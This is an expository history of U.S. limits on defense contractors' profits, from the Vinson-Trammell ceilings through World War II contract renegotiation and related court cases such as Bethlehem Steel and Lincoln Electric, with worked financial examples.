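| $8.0 million | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $696,000 |

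The old ceilings did not reward an efficient company for further savings, and the new one penalized it for them. Smith thought Congress had wanted to reduce the profits companies made by inflating costs. The rule did reduce profits, but it gave companies more reason to inflate costs.

More and more companies refused government work because, according to Smith, they could make more money selling abroad. Hensel and McClung wrote that the profit limits were making shipbuilders and aircraft manufacturers reluctant to sign contracts and delaying the war program.

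Companies also worried about what would happen to new factories after the emergency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quoted in Time's *Mr. Knudsen's Eggs*, said that businesses feared "very heavy losses of capital" and years of dispute with the government over profits and taxes. A company might spend $1 million on a plant that would be useless in two years, while the tax authorities assumed it would last for twenty. William Knudsen, who ran defense production, persuaded President Roosevelt to support a bill that would let companies write off the cost over five years. Roosevelt feared that Congress would reject a plain concession to business, so he attached the bill to a limit on excess profits, which delayed it. *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940), from the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, records joint hearings in August on the tax, the write-off and the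 suspension of the Vinson-Trammell Act as one package.

These two complaints were connected, because the speed of the write-off affected how much profit a contract appeared to make. Suppose a company receives $10 million over two years, has running costs of $8.2 million and builds a $1 million plant that is worthless afterwards. Its true profit is $800,000, or 8 percent of receipts. If officials let it charge only 5 percent of the plant's cost each year, its profit appears to be $1.7 million. It must then hand over the excess above the limit, even though it has already spent $900,000 of that apparent profit on the plant. The table shows what the company would have left after paying for the plant, ignoring income tax.

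| | Write-off of 5% a year | Write-off over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% ceiling | $300,000 gain | $600,000 gain |
| June 1940 ceiling | $178,000 loss | $148,000 gain |

In this example, the lower ceiling turns a modest gain into a loss, and the faster write-off would restore a small profit. The write-off mattered much less to a company that could use an existing factory.

Figures from Navy contractors suggest that most could have accepted an 8 percent limit. The House Naval Affairs Committee's survey, which mainly covered January 1940 to November 1941, found an average profit of 7.99 percent, as Time reported. That is a percentage of cost, and the same figures, $288 million of profit on $3.9 billion of contracts, give 7.4 percent of the price. Congress later lifted the ceiling from contracts signed in those years, so the limit does not explain the low average.

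A ceiling above the average profit can still deter companies whose results vary from one contract to the next. Suppose a company makes $1.6 million on one $10 million contract and loses $100,000 on another the following year, for an overall return of 7.5 percent. Under the June rule it could keep only about $731,000 of the first year's profit, which would cut its overall return to about 3.2 percent.

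Congress began easing the ceilings on September 9, when it removed aircraft from the Vinson-Trammell limits. The October 8 law that created the excess profits tax also allowed the five-year write-off and suspended the ceilings for companies subject to the tax. Congress made nearly all of these changes within a month, so the timing does not show which mattered most. The ceiling was probably the larger obstacle for aircraft makers with foreign customers, since their limit had fallen by a third. The write-off was probably more important to companies that had to build new factories. Some of the delay may also have been bargaining, since companies had good reason to wait before signing while Congress considered better terms.

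### Suspension, revival and repeal

The Treasury's rules for measuring costs stayed in use after the ceiling was suspended. The Treasury had issued a new version in August 1940, less than two months before the suspension, and the Army and Navy used it until April 1942 to decide which costs to reimburse on most of their fixed-fee contracts. The Renegotiation Act of 1951 suspended the ceilings again, this time for contracts subject to renegotiation. The ceilings applied again to receipts after September 30, 1976, when that Act lapsed.

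The revived limits were still 10 percent for ships and 12 percent for aircraft, with a $10,000 threshold. According to *An Economic Perspective on the Law of Excessive Profits Recovery*, the tax service was relying on regulations written in 1937 and had begun to draft new ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, thought the old law covered too many businesses. The low threshold brought in almost every tier of subcontractors and suppliers, including many small businesses that had never faced a profit limit (GAO 1980).

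In April 1981 GAO called the Act "outdated, inequitable, and unworkable." If Congress kept the law, GAO suggested raising the threshold to at least $5 million, covering all military purchases and applying the limit only to contracts awarded without competition. It also wanted to measure profit against investment instead of price, which would have weakened the reward for higher costs. Two months later, GAO's *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981) recommended that Congress at least keep a law ready for national emergencies.

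Congress adopted the idea of emergency controls that December. It repealed the fixed ceilings and, in section 2382 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, gave the President the power to control excessive profits on defense contracts after a declaration of war or national emergency. The President had to consult the Secretaries of Defense, the Treasury and Commerce, and send the rules to Congress within 60 days of the declaration. Congress then had 60 legislative days to reject them. The rules could last five years, with extensions of up to a year at a time.

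The new law defined excessive profits as those that were "unconscionable" or amounted to unjust enrichment. Officials had to consider the kind of business, the complexity of the work and the capital it required. Congress also barred enforcement of the old limits for contracts signed between October 1, 1976, and December 1, 1981, so companies that signed after the limits returned never had to pay.

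Section 2102 of Congress' *Public Law 103-355* (1994) repealed the emergency power. Congress reused the power's old section number in 2003 for an unrelated rule on combining contracts, then repealed that as well, as Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) records. A president who wanted the 1981 power back would need a new law from Congress.

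## Renegotiation of war contracts, 1942 to 1945

After Congress suspended the fixed ceilings in October 1940, the excess profits tax was the main legal limit on what contractors could earn. In April 1942 Congress added renegotiation, which was far more flexible because the law set no percentage and let officials recover excessive profits in cash or by cutting the price of later deliveries. Company executives settled the amount with government boards made up mostly of businessmen. Recoveries on work up to the end of 1945 came to about $11 billion before tax credits.

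### Pricing blindfolded

After Pearl Harbor the Army was ordering weapons that the chosen firm had never made or had made only in small numbers, and some that nobody had made before. *Renegotiation and Procurement*, an article by the War Department lawyers Marbury and Bowie, described pricing as "a game in which all concerned were blindfolded." General Somervell, who ran Army supply, told a Senate subcommittee that costs would be high while a firm converted its plant and trained its workers, then drop suddenly at a time and by an amount that nobody could foresee. Often neither side would know until the end of a contract whether it had produced a heavy loss or a large profit.

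A firm in this position protects itself by asking for a high price. If it thinks a new gunsight could cost between $600 and $1,000 to make, it might ask for $1,080, which covers the worst case and a modest profit. If the cost turns out to be $650, the firm makes $430 on each gunsight, about 40 percent of the price, without deceiving anyone.

Paying the firm's costs plus a fixed fee would avoid this, but it would remove the firm's reason to economize and require a great deal of auditing. In March 1942 the War Department therefore authorized two new contract clauses. One lowered the price automatically if a test run showed costs below the estimate. The other let the parties renegotiate the price, up or down, once they had some actual cost data. Both were meant to work early in the contract, so that the firm would fill most of the order at a fixed price and could keep whatever it saved. The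 department also asked firms with large profits on older contracts to lower their prices voluntarily. One firm agreed to a cut expected to be worth $40 million.

### From Jack & Heintz to the statute

Congress did not wait to see how the clauses worked. Several committees were already studying war profits when the House Naval Affairs Committee exposed Jack & Heintz. The firm made its starters for less than half what the Navy paid, but its employee bonuses probably did more to make the case famous. An assistant controller who had left a $2,300 job received a $10,000 bonus after less than two months, according to Time. The bonuses also reduced the company's federal income tax by about $734,000, though the government recovered much of that through the recipients' personal taxes.

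William Jack, the president, offered to refund any profit above 6 percent and to stop executive bonuses. Smith reports that the company cut prices by $10 million on $50 million of unfinished contracts, and that other firms quickly cut their prices too to avoid similar publicity. These concessions did not satisfy Congress. It also had new reason to think the courts would not help, because the Supreme Court had just refused to reopen Bethlehem Steel's contracts from the First World War.

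On March 28, 1942, Representative Case of South Dakota proposed an amendment to a military spending bill. It would have withheld the final payment on any contract until the contractor agreed to renegotiate. Under House rules an opponent could block a proposal that gave officials this kind of discretion, so Case replaced it with a flat limit of 6 percent. The House adopted it without debate, 70 to 8.

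The military departments thought a flat percentage limit on profit would bring back the faults of the old ceilings. The *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943), which the Maritime Commission also issued, gives the example of a firm that develops a weapon over several years in its own plant. The government then provides a second producer with a free factory, free patent licenses and the first firm's know-how. The second producer may well have lower costs, but it has done less to earn its profit. If it is inexperienced, its costs may be twice as high, and a flat percentage would allow it twice the profit.

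At the request of the Senate subcommittee's chairman, the departments drafted a substitute modeled on their own contract clauses. Congress rewrote it before the bill became law on April 28.

| | Departments' draft | Law of April 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Money already paid to the contractor | Mostly left alone | Open to recovery |
| Renegotiation clause in new contracts | Only where officials expected excessive profits | Required above $100,000 |
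| If the contractor would not agree | No power to compel | Officials could fix the price, on the usual reading |
| Time for renegotiation | During the contract | Until three years after the war |

One surviving part of the draft required officials to disallow salaries and bonuses above a reasonable amount, which would have covered most of what Jack & Heintz was doing. The law was much less clear about profit. It defined excessive profits as any part of a price "found as a result of renegotiation to represent excessive profits," which Time called a masterpiece of ambiguity.

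### Reviewing a whole year

The United States had some 3 million war contracts by late 1942, and under the new law the government could reopen almost any of them until three years after the war. Contractors were reluctant to sign on those terms, and officials could not examine every contract. So the departments reviewed all of a company's war business for one fiscal year and then cleared the company for that year. Losses on some contracts offset profits on others, and accountants no longer had to divide costs among hundreds of orders.

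This made the law workable but also changed its purpose. Officials usually waited for the year's accounts, by which time the company had already spent the money and delivered the goods. Marbury and Bowie, who defended the program, admitted that renegotiation in those early months was "merely a discretionary excess profits tax" of 100 percent.

Congress approved the annual method in amendments of October 1942. The amendments also gave contractors credit for taxes already paid, protected settlements from being reopened, and exempted companies with war sales of $100,000 a year or less. A fuller revision, the Renegotiation Act of 1943, became law on February 25, 1944, as part of the delayed Revenue Act of 1943. It made annual review of all war business the standard method and created the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board to set common policies centrally. It also listed the factors that officials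 had to consider and let contractors appeal to the Tax Court.

The exemption rose to $500,000 of war sales because keeping the lower limit would have meant about five times as much work for very little extra money, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation Act of 1951* (1951).

The departments had asked for the higher exemption, but they opposed other parts of the revision. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Data on Renegotiation of Contracts* (1943), a comparison of the House bill with the departments' comments, they did not want the central board to review their cases. They preferred the Court of Claims, with limited powers of review, to the Tax Court. They also objected to a House committee's view that officials should consider the cost of returning to peacetime production.

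### How a case ran

The process is easiest to follow in the Army. Boyd, a lieutenant colonel and member of the War Department's Price Adjustment Board, described the Army's 1943 procedure in detail in *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*.

An office in the War Department, acting for all the agencies, searched summaries of income tax returns for companies that might have made excessive profits, then wrote to each one for more information. A manufacturer had to send balance sheets and income statements for 1941, 1942 and 1943 to date. It also had to separate its war and civilian sales, describe its pre-war business, list everyone who had earned more than $10,000 in a year since 1940, and report any government loans or equipment.

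Two analysts read the reply independently. If they saw grounds for a case, the office assigned the company to one department, which handled all the company's war work, including sales to other departments and work as a subcontractor. Where possible, the office assigned companies that made similar products to the same department so its staff could compare them. In September 1943, the Army's price adjustment sections had 1,644 people, including 356 cost analysts and statisticians.

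The staff began by deciding what counted as a cost. They accepted reasonable advertising that kept a company's name before the public, but generally charged advertisements for particular products to its civilian business. They judged salaries both by their increase since January 1939 and by what similar companies paid. They rejected reserves for converting plants back after the war, because nobody knew when that would happen or what it would cost. They allowed the five-year write-off of new war plants that Congress had granted in 1940, though a company that would still own a valuable factory after the war might have to accept a smaller profit.

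Company executives then met the board to argue for their figures. Preparations could be slow. Lincoln Electric did not have its conference on its 1942 profits until September 1943, after a year of correspondence. If the two sides agreed, the company could pay cash, reduce its prices on future deliveries, or both. A subcontractor could pay the government directly or cut its price to the main contractor, which then had to pass the saving on. The head of an Army supply branch could sign a settlement with a company whose total sales were no more than $10 million. For larger companies, the War Department's board had to review the settlement and the Under Secretary had to approve it.

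If the first negotiations failed, the War Department's own negotiators took over. If they failed too, the government could issue a unilateral order, approved by the Under Secretary of War, that set the refund without the company's consent. From 1944 the company could challenge the order in the Tax Court. Under the House bill, the court would decide the case afresh and could set a larger refund than the board had, and the company could not postpone payment by appealing.

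### Seven factors and no formula

The 1943 Act listed seven factors, most of which the boards were already using. The table combines the wording in the House bill with the explanations in the departments' joint statement.

| Factor | How officials applied it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Allowed more profit to a firm that cut costs, met its quantity and quality targets, and saved materials and labor |
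| Reasonableness of costs and profits | Compared the firm with its own pre-war earnings and with other producers, and expected a lower margin as volume grew |
| Public and private capital | Allowed less to a firm that relied on government plant or money |
| Risk | Allowed more to a firm that had accepted a low fixed price or an unfamiliar product |
| Contribution to the war effort | Gave credit for inventions and for teaching other producers |
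| Character of the business | Considered the difficulty of the work, the use of subcontractors and how quickly capital turned over |
| Other factors | Left room for anything that the public interest and fair dealing required |

Neither the Act nor the regulations set a weight for any factor. Marbury testified for the War Department before the Senate Finance Committee in September 1942, and Senator Radcliffe asked him how a contractor could plan without knowing whether the board would allow 3 percent or 30. Marbury replied that he knew of no conceivable formula, but that businessmen on the boards and in the companies came surprisingly close to agreement. He conceded that contractors could not know the most a board might demand from them.

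Senator Taft raised the harder objection that there was "no real reward for efficiency any more." A contractor with high costs would recover them and keep a reasonable profit, while one that cut its costs would have its profit negotiated down. Marbury answered that the boards allowed a larger profit when savings came from the firm's own efficiency, and that purchasing officers still set fixed prices as closely as they could.

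Renegotiation boards needed to tell profit earned through efficiency from profit due to a bad first estimate. If a firm had asked for a very high price, the boards sensibly reduced its allowed profit toward the fee it might have earned on a cost-plus contract, because it had taken little risk of loss. A firm that had priced close to its costs could keep more. This gave contractors some reason to ask for lower prices, if they trusted the board to notice. But a company that found a cheaper method halfway through a generously priced contract would still have had trouble proving how much of its profit came from that method.

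A settlement with one company could set the formula for others. Time reported that the Maritime Commission took $6.3 million of the $24.0 million that Henry Kaiser's Oregon Shipbuilding had made on its first 181 Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo ship. The commission then announced that it would treat every yard in the original program the same way. Time put the remaining profit at $25,000 a ship, or about 1½ percent. The settlement left about $97,000 a ship, so Time's figure must be after tax.

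### A worked example

A hypothetical company made plumbing fittings before the war and shell fuses in 1943. It sold $20 million of fuses, ten times its pre-war sales, and reported a profit of $3.3 million. The board disallowed deductions of $150,000 for executive pay and $250,000 for a reserve to cover the return to plumbing, which raised the profit to $3.7 million, or 18.5 percent of sales.

Before the war the company earned 8 percent. The board thinks 8 percent would be generous on such a large volume, especially since the government owns most of the machinery. The company replies that it has cut its price twice, delivered early and trained a competitor's foremen, and asks for 14 percent. They settle on 11 percent, or $2.2 million. No rule sets that figure, and another board might have chosen 10 or 12 percent.

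| | |
|---|---|
| Profit under the board's rules | $3,700,000 |
| Profit the company may keep, before tax | $2,200,000 |
| Excessive profit | $1,500,000 |
| Credit for income and excess profits taxes on it | $1,200,000 |
| Cash the company must pay | $300,000 |

The $1.2 million tax credit assumes that the tax authorities use the same profit figure and that the company is subject to the 80 percent cap on combined taxes. The government has already collected that amount in tax, so the company repays only the remaining $300,000 of the $1.5 million in excessive profit. The company also loses the promised post-war refund of 10 percent of the excess profits tax, which is another $120,000 here, so the total cost to its owners is $420,000. If the company had settled before filing its tax return, it could have left the excessive profit out of its income and refunded the whole $1.5 million.

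### What the government recovered

Smith gives the totals from the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board's final report, published in May 1951. Renegotiation recovered about $11 billion on $223 billion of sales, or about 5 percent. After credit for taxes, the government gained about $4 billion, less than 2 percent of sales. Administration cost about $41 million, or 1 percent of the net gain. The $41 million probably excludes what contractors spent on accountants, lawyers and their own executives' time.

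The net figure better measures what renegotiation added to the excess profits tax. Most of the other $7 billion would have gone to the Treasury anyway, though companies would later have reclaimed some of it through the post-war refund and by carrying back unused credits.

Renegotiation also lowered average profit margins before tax from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales, according to a 1949 study cited in *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register*. A cut of 7.7 percentage points on the board's total of $223 billion would have recovered about $17 billion, not the board's figure of $11 billion. The most likely explanation is that the averages cover only companies that had to give something back, while the $223 billion includes many that the boards cleared. If so, 18.5 percent overstates the typical war contractor's margin.

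The board also claimed several benefits that it could not measure. It believed that voluntary refunds and price cuts had been substantial, that contractors had set prices closer to their costs because they knew a review was coming, and that lower prices had helped to restrain inflation. It added that business had avoided the hostility and investigations that followed the First World War.

The claim about voluntary price cuts is plausible, but the best-known examples, the $40 million reduction and Jack & Heintz's $10 million cut, both came before the law passed. They show that publicity and pressure from a large customer could lower prices, and perhaps that the threat of legislation could, but they do not show what the statute itself achieved.

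Renegotiation could even have raised prices. Marbury and Bowie warned that a purchasing officer who expected a later review might bargain less hard, and that a contractor who expected to lose its extra profit might stop trying to cut costs. Prices did fall during the war as factories learned to produce in volume, but they would have fallen somewhat without renegotiation. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar products with and without the threat of review, which the board's report did not do. The $4 billion figure is solid, but the claim that renegotiation led to closer pricing was the informed opinion of the people who ran the program.

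### The Canadian alternative

Canada put more effort into preventing excessive profits. Withrow attributed this to a carefully planned purchasing program, whereas American officers in 1940 and 1941 had wanted deliveries first and paid little attention to cost. Withrow accepted that high profits were useful at the start, when companies had to be persuaded to give up their normal business. Once they had converted their factories, the government could control their profits more strictly, and by 1942 Canada thought it could largely do without the profit motive.

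The advantage of prevention is that a company never receives the money, so it cannot spend it on bonuses or come to depend on it. But Canadian officials could not predict the cost of a new weapon any better than American officials could. Planned purchasing must have worked best for familiar goods, or after the first production runs. Withrow wrote in November 1942, when renegotiation was only seven months old, and could not yet compare the two countries' final results.

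By then the War Department was moving toward the Canadian approach. In January 1943 it authorized contracts that reset the price every three to six months based on recent costs. If officials thought a new price was fair, they could exempt it from later renegotiation, which let the company keep any further savings until the next reset. The department could use these contracts only where a company kept good cost accounts, had enough production experience to forecast the next few months, and held an order large enough to justify the repeated bargaining.

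## How contractors responded to renegotiation

Most contractors settled. By the end of July 1943 the price adjustment boards had reviewed 4,866 cases. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told the House Ways and Means Committee soon afterward that he knew of none in which the two sides had ultimately failed to agree. The lawyer Hult Wilson collected this testimony and that of the program's opponents in *Renegotiation* (1943). About 40 percent of the companies owed nothing, and 6 or 7 percent had lost money on war work. The rest gave up $1.79 billion in refunds and $2.17 billion in lower prices on future deliveries.

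Some of these companies agreed because they saw little choice. One congressman said that 86 businessmen in his community had asked him not to repeat their names in Washington. Maurice Karker, who had chaired the War Department's board, replied that nobody had threatened reprisals and that the fear was "in much greater volume than the justification."

### Refunds, settlements and spending

Some firms returned money before the law required it. Patterson told senators in September 1942 that war contracts had often produced very large profits that the contractors "neither anticipated nor wished to retain," according to the Senate Finance Committee's record. Others, such as the companies that cut their prices after the Jack & Heintz scandal, acted out of fear of publicity. Even voluntary cuts involved some pressure, because the Army and Navy could place or cancel orders as they chose. According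 to the committee's record, the departments wrote in December 1943 that they would have used those powers to get similar reductions without the statute.

Once the law passed, contractors usually negotiated, as Henry Kaiser's shipyard did over its Liberty ships. By December 1943 the agreements covered more than $5 billion in refunds and price cuts, before taxes. Preparing for a review could be a burden. One cotton mill, which did less than a fifth of its business with the government, had four auditors and eighteen clerks separating out the costs of that work. A lumber company spent about $3,000 on its review and was found to owe nothing.

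Wilson guessed that renegotiation cost business about $50 million in total, assuming an average of $10,000 a case. The National City Bank estimated that taxes would have captured 70 percent of the $3.96 billion in recoveries anyway, so the government's net gain was about $1.2 billion. On those figures, companies spent roughly 4 cents for each extra dollar the government received.

A company could also spend its profit before a board reviewed it. For example, a firm that earned $3 million and expected the board to leave it $2 million could spend the other $1 million on repairs and extra staff without leaving its owners worse off, provided the board accepted the spending as a cost. Jack & Heintz had used bonuses to reduce its taxable profit in the same way. The boards could reject an inflated salary fairly easily, but they found it much harder to prove that a factory had hired too many people.

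The best evidence that high recapture rates encouraged waste came from Britain, which had a 100 percent excess profits tax. A parliamentary committee gave considerable weight to the argument that this tax had removed the incentive to keep costs down, even under fixed-price contracts. The American boards tried to avoid that result by leaving efficient firms a larger profit.

### Northern Pump and the press campaign

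Northern Pump, a Minneapolis company that supplied the Navy, publicly opposed renegotiation. It met the Navy's board in June 1942 and later that year published a pamphlet, *Dictatorship over United States Industry under Public Law 528*. In the subtitle, the company accused the law of sabotaging production and helping to lose the war. In November, Newsweek ran a story about the company's combative head under the headline "One Rugged Individualist vs. the Fuddy-Duddies," according to *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register*.

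Others had already criticized renegotiation. In August the journalist John T. Flynn wrote in Barron's that it had brought back the cost-plus contracts of the First World War. The Wall Street Journal called it a menace in September, and the New York State Chamber of Commerce urged its repeal in October.

Officials answered with speeches, radio talks and articles, including one by Patterson in Dun's Review. One official, Karker, called the law "a dangerous and un-American statute" but said the dangers of the war justified it.

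Many opponents wanted to weaken the law more than to end it. Smith cites a 1948 study by Richards Osborne, which found that business groups usually began by condemning excessive profits, then called the law unconstitutional and proposed amendments that would have gutted it or exempted their own industry. Time magazine reported in 1943 that almost no one objected to the law's principle.

### Lincoln Electric refuses to pay

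James Lincoln, the president and owner of Lincoln Electric in Cleveland, objected to the principle of renegotiation. Sales of his company's welding equipment had boomed as shipyards and aircraft factories expanded. On September 24, 1943, he met Navy officials to discuss the company's 1942 profits.

Lincoln said less about the amount than about who would decide it. He told the Ways and Means Committee that under this "un-American law" five men could ruin any industry in the country. He also said that winning the war was less important than the freedom of the individual. When a congressman challenged him, he said that a country that won the war and lost its freedom would be no better off.

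The $3.25 million refund that the Navy set would have cost the company only about $600,000 after taxes. The top excess profits tax rate for 1942 was 81 percent after the promised post-war tax refund, so the company could have kept only about 19 cents of each disputed dollar, or $617,500 in total.

Lincoln refused to settle and published a pamphlet, which appeared in the Congressional Record that October. On November 3 the company sued the Secretary and Under Secretary of the Navy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to have the Act declared unconstitutional, according to *Lincoln Electric Co. v. Knox* (1944). The government asked for judgment without a trial. The judges issued opinions in August 1944 and July 1947. By the second opinion, the Supreme Court had ruled against another contractor, and the judges held that its decision controlled Lincoln's case, according to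 vLex's *Aircraft & Diesel Equipment Corporation v. Hirsch*. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment against Lincoln on June 14, 1948, more than four and a half years after the company sued.

A company that refused to pay could still lose the money. Lord Manufacturing, of Erie, Pennsylvania, contested the government's findings for 1942, 1943 and 1944. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Stimson*, the government proposed to deduct the first two years' refunds from what it owed the firm.

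### The main objections and the replies

Businessmen complained most about uncertainty. A General Electric vice president told the House Naval Affairs Committee that companies did not know what a board would allow or when they could close their books. A committee member pointed out that the Treasury also kept tax returns open for years. "We have gotten used to that," the witness replied. "This is another one on top of it." Contractors also told the War Department that the uncertainty made it harder to borrow from banks or decide on dividends. Officials replied that they reviewed each year only once and then cleared it.

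A formula would have reduced the uncertainty, but neither side thought one could work. The General Electric witness took this as a reason to drop renegotiation, while Patterson took it as a reason to rely on experienced judgment. Patterson said that if a company had made $60 million and the board thought $30 million was enough, no one could put a dollar figure on each factor in the decision.

This was a reasonable defense of using judgment, but it did little to justify secrecy. One contractor said that the Atlanta office had refused to explain its decision because the criteria were secret. Representative Disney, a lawyer, protested that judges had to give reasons. The departments opposed having to give contractors written reasons on request. They argued that a written account of a company's failings would cause more disputes than the refund itself and spoil the informal meetings in which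 most cases ended. But a company that does not know the reasons cannot tell whether it was treated the same as its competitors.

Contractors shared Senator Taft's worry that renegotiation left efficiency unrewarded. A partner in a young business testified that it had won practically all its work by competitive bidding. When he credited its profits to efficiency, the reviewing officer told him that efficiency should pay for inefficiency. Officials insisted that their policy was the opposite, so the partner's account suggests that at least one officer did not follow it. Wilson accepted that the boards had been able to reward low-cost production. He also reported that companies had kept an average of about 6 percent, but an average cannot show whether the efficient ones kept more.

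Contractors also objected that the government could escape a bad bargain but they could not. Annual review, which set losses against profits, only partly addressed this, because a company that lost money overall got nothing from the boards.

### The aircraft makers' case

The remaining complaint was that boards would not let companies set aside money for the return to peacetime production. Aircraft makers had expanded more than anyone, and the Aerospace Industries Association's mid-1944 brief gives the fullest version of their case.

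The manufacturers first pointed to how little they had kept. After taxes and renegotiation, Du Pont retained 13.8 percent of its 1942 sales and Eastman Kodak 10.5 percent, while United Aircraft retained 3.3 percent and Grumman 2.4 percent. Aircraft makers also paid unusually heavy excess profits taxes because they had earned little in the years before the war.

Contractors then described how close they were to running out of cash. A Harvard Business School study of eleven companies found that, at the end of 1942, the average aircraft maker had $1.09 in cash, inventories and money owed to it for every dollar due within a year, compared with $2.20 for companies in other industries. The typical aircraft maker owed the government $49.5 million and had $29.3 million in cash and securities. If the inventories for which the companies were responsible lost 11.6 percent of their value, their working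 capital would be wiped out. Few companies could be sure what they had in stock, because a full count would have slowed production.

The manufacturers listed six risks:

- losses on inventory when the government canceled contracts
- costs that Army or Navy auditors might refuse to reimburse on cost-plus-fixed-fee work
- further costs that the General Accounting Office might reject
- debts to subcontractors, which the company had to pay whether or not the government paid it
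- the expense of shrinking and re-equipping factories
- a market full of surplus aircraft, with an estimated 14,000 transport planes available by the end of 1944

They also estimated that designing one large commercial transport would cost about $15 million, and therefore proposed a regulation that would let boards allow extra profit to industries whose weapons needed constant research.

The figures on cash are the most convincing part of the brief. The comparison of profit margins is weaker, because a low margin on very large sales can be a high return on the owners' capital. If a company's sales were ten times that capital, a 2.4 percent margin would be a 24 percent return. A larger profit allowance was also a poorly targeted remedy for some of the six risks. If the government was slow or unfair in paying for canceled contracts, it could fix that directly, whereas extra profit would also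 go to companies that never suffered the loss.

Officials thought reconversion costs were too uncertain to allow for, and companies could reclaim some wartime tax after a bad post-war year. But a refund that arrived months later would not help a company meet payroll the week its contracts ended.

### What Congress granted in 1944

Many industries wanted exemptions. In September 1942 lumber producers and Minnesota Mining, now 3M, sent the Senate proposed amendments, and builders and architects sent statements. Senator Taft suggested a broader distinction between contracts won by competitive bidding and negotiated ones. According to the Senate Finance Committee's hearings, he pointed out that under the law an official could come back years later and complain about the price of beans.

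The House bill of 1943 would have exempted canned fruit and vegetables, as well as machine tools and supplies that did not become part of a weapon. The departments objected to the first exemption because an investigation suggested that canners might have made substantial excessive profits. They took no position on the second, but warned that it would make very large amounts of excessive profit unrecoverable, and listed refunds already collected from companies it would cover. They also expected the remaining contractors to be less willing to settle if others were exempt. They did not object to a discretionary power to exempt standard commercial goods sold under normal competition.

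By December the campaign had begun to hurt business. The Washington Post ran an editorial titled "War Profiteers," and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau warned that the tax bill containing the renegotiation changes could lead to a scandal. The New York Times columnist Arthur Krock wrote that business could make itself "the postwar goat." Congress passed the revised law in February 1944.

| What contractors wanted | Officials' position in December 1943 | The 1944 law |
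|---|---|---|
| A higher exemption for small contractors | Had suggested it themselves | Raised from $100,000 to $500,000 of war sales a year |
| Standards for excessive profit | Accepted a list of factors but not a formula | Seven factors, with no weights |
| A right of appeal | Wanted limited review by the Court of Claims | Appeal to the Tax Court, which could set the amount itself |
| More uniform treatment | Accepted a central policy board but did not want it to review their cases | War Contracts Price Adjustment Board |
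| Allowance for reconversion costs | Strongly opposed it | No reserves; aircraft makers were still asking months later |

Smith concluded that most companies came to prefer renegotiation to the alternatives, though they kept objecting to the procedure. The preference made financial sense, partly because most of the money a company refunded would otherwise have gone to taxes. Boards left companies an average profit of about 6 percent, the limit that Representative Case had proposed for everyone, but a company with good grounds could argue for more. Britain was taking all excess profits in tax, and American officials could also have ordered goods at prices they set themselves.

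Companies also gained some protection for their reputations. Patterson predicted that after the war people would allege profiteering, and a company that had been through renegotiation could answer by pointing to its settlement. Lewis Brown, the president of Johns-Manville, which made building materials, wanted an end to the uncertainty but accepted "some method such as the renegotiation law" if profits were still excessive after tax.

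### Whether production or bidding suffered

Wilson, who supported renegotiation with reforms, conceded that it might have slowed production "to some degree," but gave no measurement. He also reported that no one had identified a company that renegotiation had forced to close. Patterson said that the negotiations themselves should take a contractor no more than a few days a year, but preparing for them kept 22 people busy at the cotton mill. These were mostly accountants and clerks, so the direct effect on output was probably small.

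Aircraft production rose sharply. American factories built 19,290 military planes in 1941, 47,873 in 1942 and 85,946 in 1943. West Coast manufacturers needed 1.67 hours of direct labor per pound of airframe in January 1943 and 0.87 hours in December. The price of a Flying Fortress fell from $240,000 in 1942 to $125,000 in 1944. These figures are hard to reconcile with Northern Pump's charge of sabotage, but they do not rule out a smaller effect, since costs might have fallen faster if companies had kept more of the savings.

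The effect on bidding is harder to judge because a company that disliked the terms could no longer simply turn down the work. Companies had refused contracts in 1940, but by 1942 the government could compel a manufacturer to fill its orders.

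## Court challenges to profit recovery

In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1942), the government asked judges to take back a shipbuilder's profits with no statute to rely on, and lost. The Supreme Court upheld the Renegotiation Act in June 1948, and Lincoln Electric lost its suit the same day. In both cases the justices left the control of war profits to Congress.

### Bethlehem Steel's 22 percent

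In June 1917 Congress gave the President three ways to obtain ships. He could commandeer shipyards, order ships at a price he considered reasonable and leave the builder to sue for more, or negotiate contracts. He delegated the job to the government-owned Emergency Fleet Corporation, which chose to negotiate and signed thirteen contracts with Bethlehem Shipbuilding, a subsidiary of Bethlehem Steel.

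The Fleet Corporation wanted fixed prices. Bethlehem replied that costs were rising so unpredictably that it would have to ask for too much, and proposed a formula instead. The government would pay the actual cost of each ship, plus a fixed fee and half of any savings below an agreed estimate. If a ship with a $5 million estimate and a $400,000 fee cost $4 million to build, Bethlehem would earn $900,000. With a $6 million estimate, it would earn $1.4 million for the same ship at the same cost.

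According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the ships cost about $109 million, and Bethlehem claimed a profit of about $24 million, or 22 percent of cost. Bethlehem had run practically no risk of loss. Open Casebook, a library of teaching materials for law courses, divides the profit into $11 million of fixed fees and $13 million of savings bonuses. A bonus of that size means the ships cost about $26 million less than estimated.

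The government sued for a refund, and Bethlehem sued for the part of the price it had not yet received. The government first accused Bethlehem of fraudulently inflating the estimates, but the lower courts found no evidence of fraud, and the government accepted their finding. It then argued that Bethlehem had earned the bonus only if it had made special efforts to save money. The contracts contained no such condition, so Bethlehem was entitled to half the savings whatever had caused them.

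The government next argued that it had agreed under duress, because German submarines were sinking ships, the country needed Bethlehem's yards and trained staff, and officials had to accept the company's terms or risk defeat. Justice Black, who wrote the majority opinion, knew of no earlier case in which a government had claimed to be the victim of duress by a private party. Officials could have commandeered the yards or dictated the price. Bethlehem had offered in writing to accept whatever terms the Fleet Corporation's general manager set, but the Fleet Corporation declined because it preferred a contract. One of its negotiators testified that he had worried more about speed than cost, since war profits taxes would soon deal with extreme cases.

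This idea of duress was narrower than the one in *An Economic Perspective on the Law of Excessive Profits Recovery*, which includes purchases by a buyer with no time to check the seller's figures. Lack of time does not explain Bethlehem's profits very well either. The court-appointed master found that Bethlehem earned more on the contracts whose estimates the Fleet Corporation had checked than on those it had accepted unchecked.

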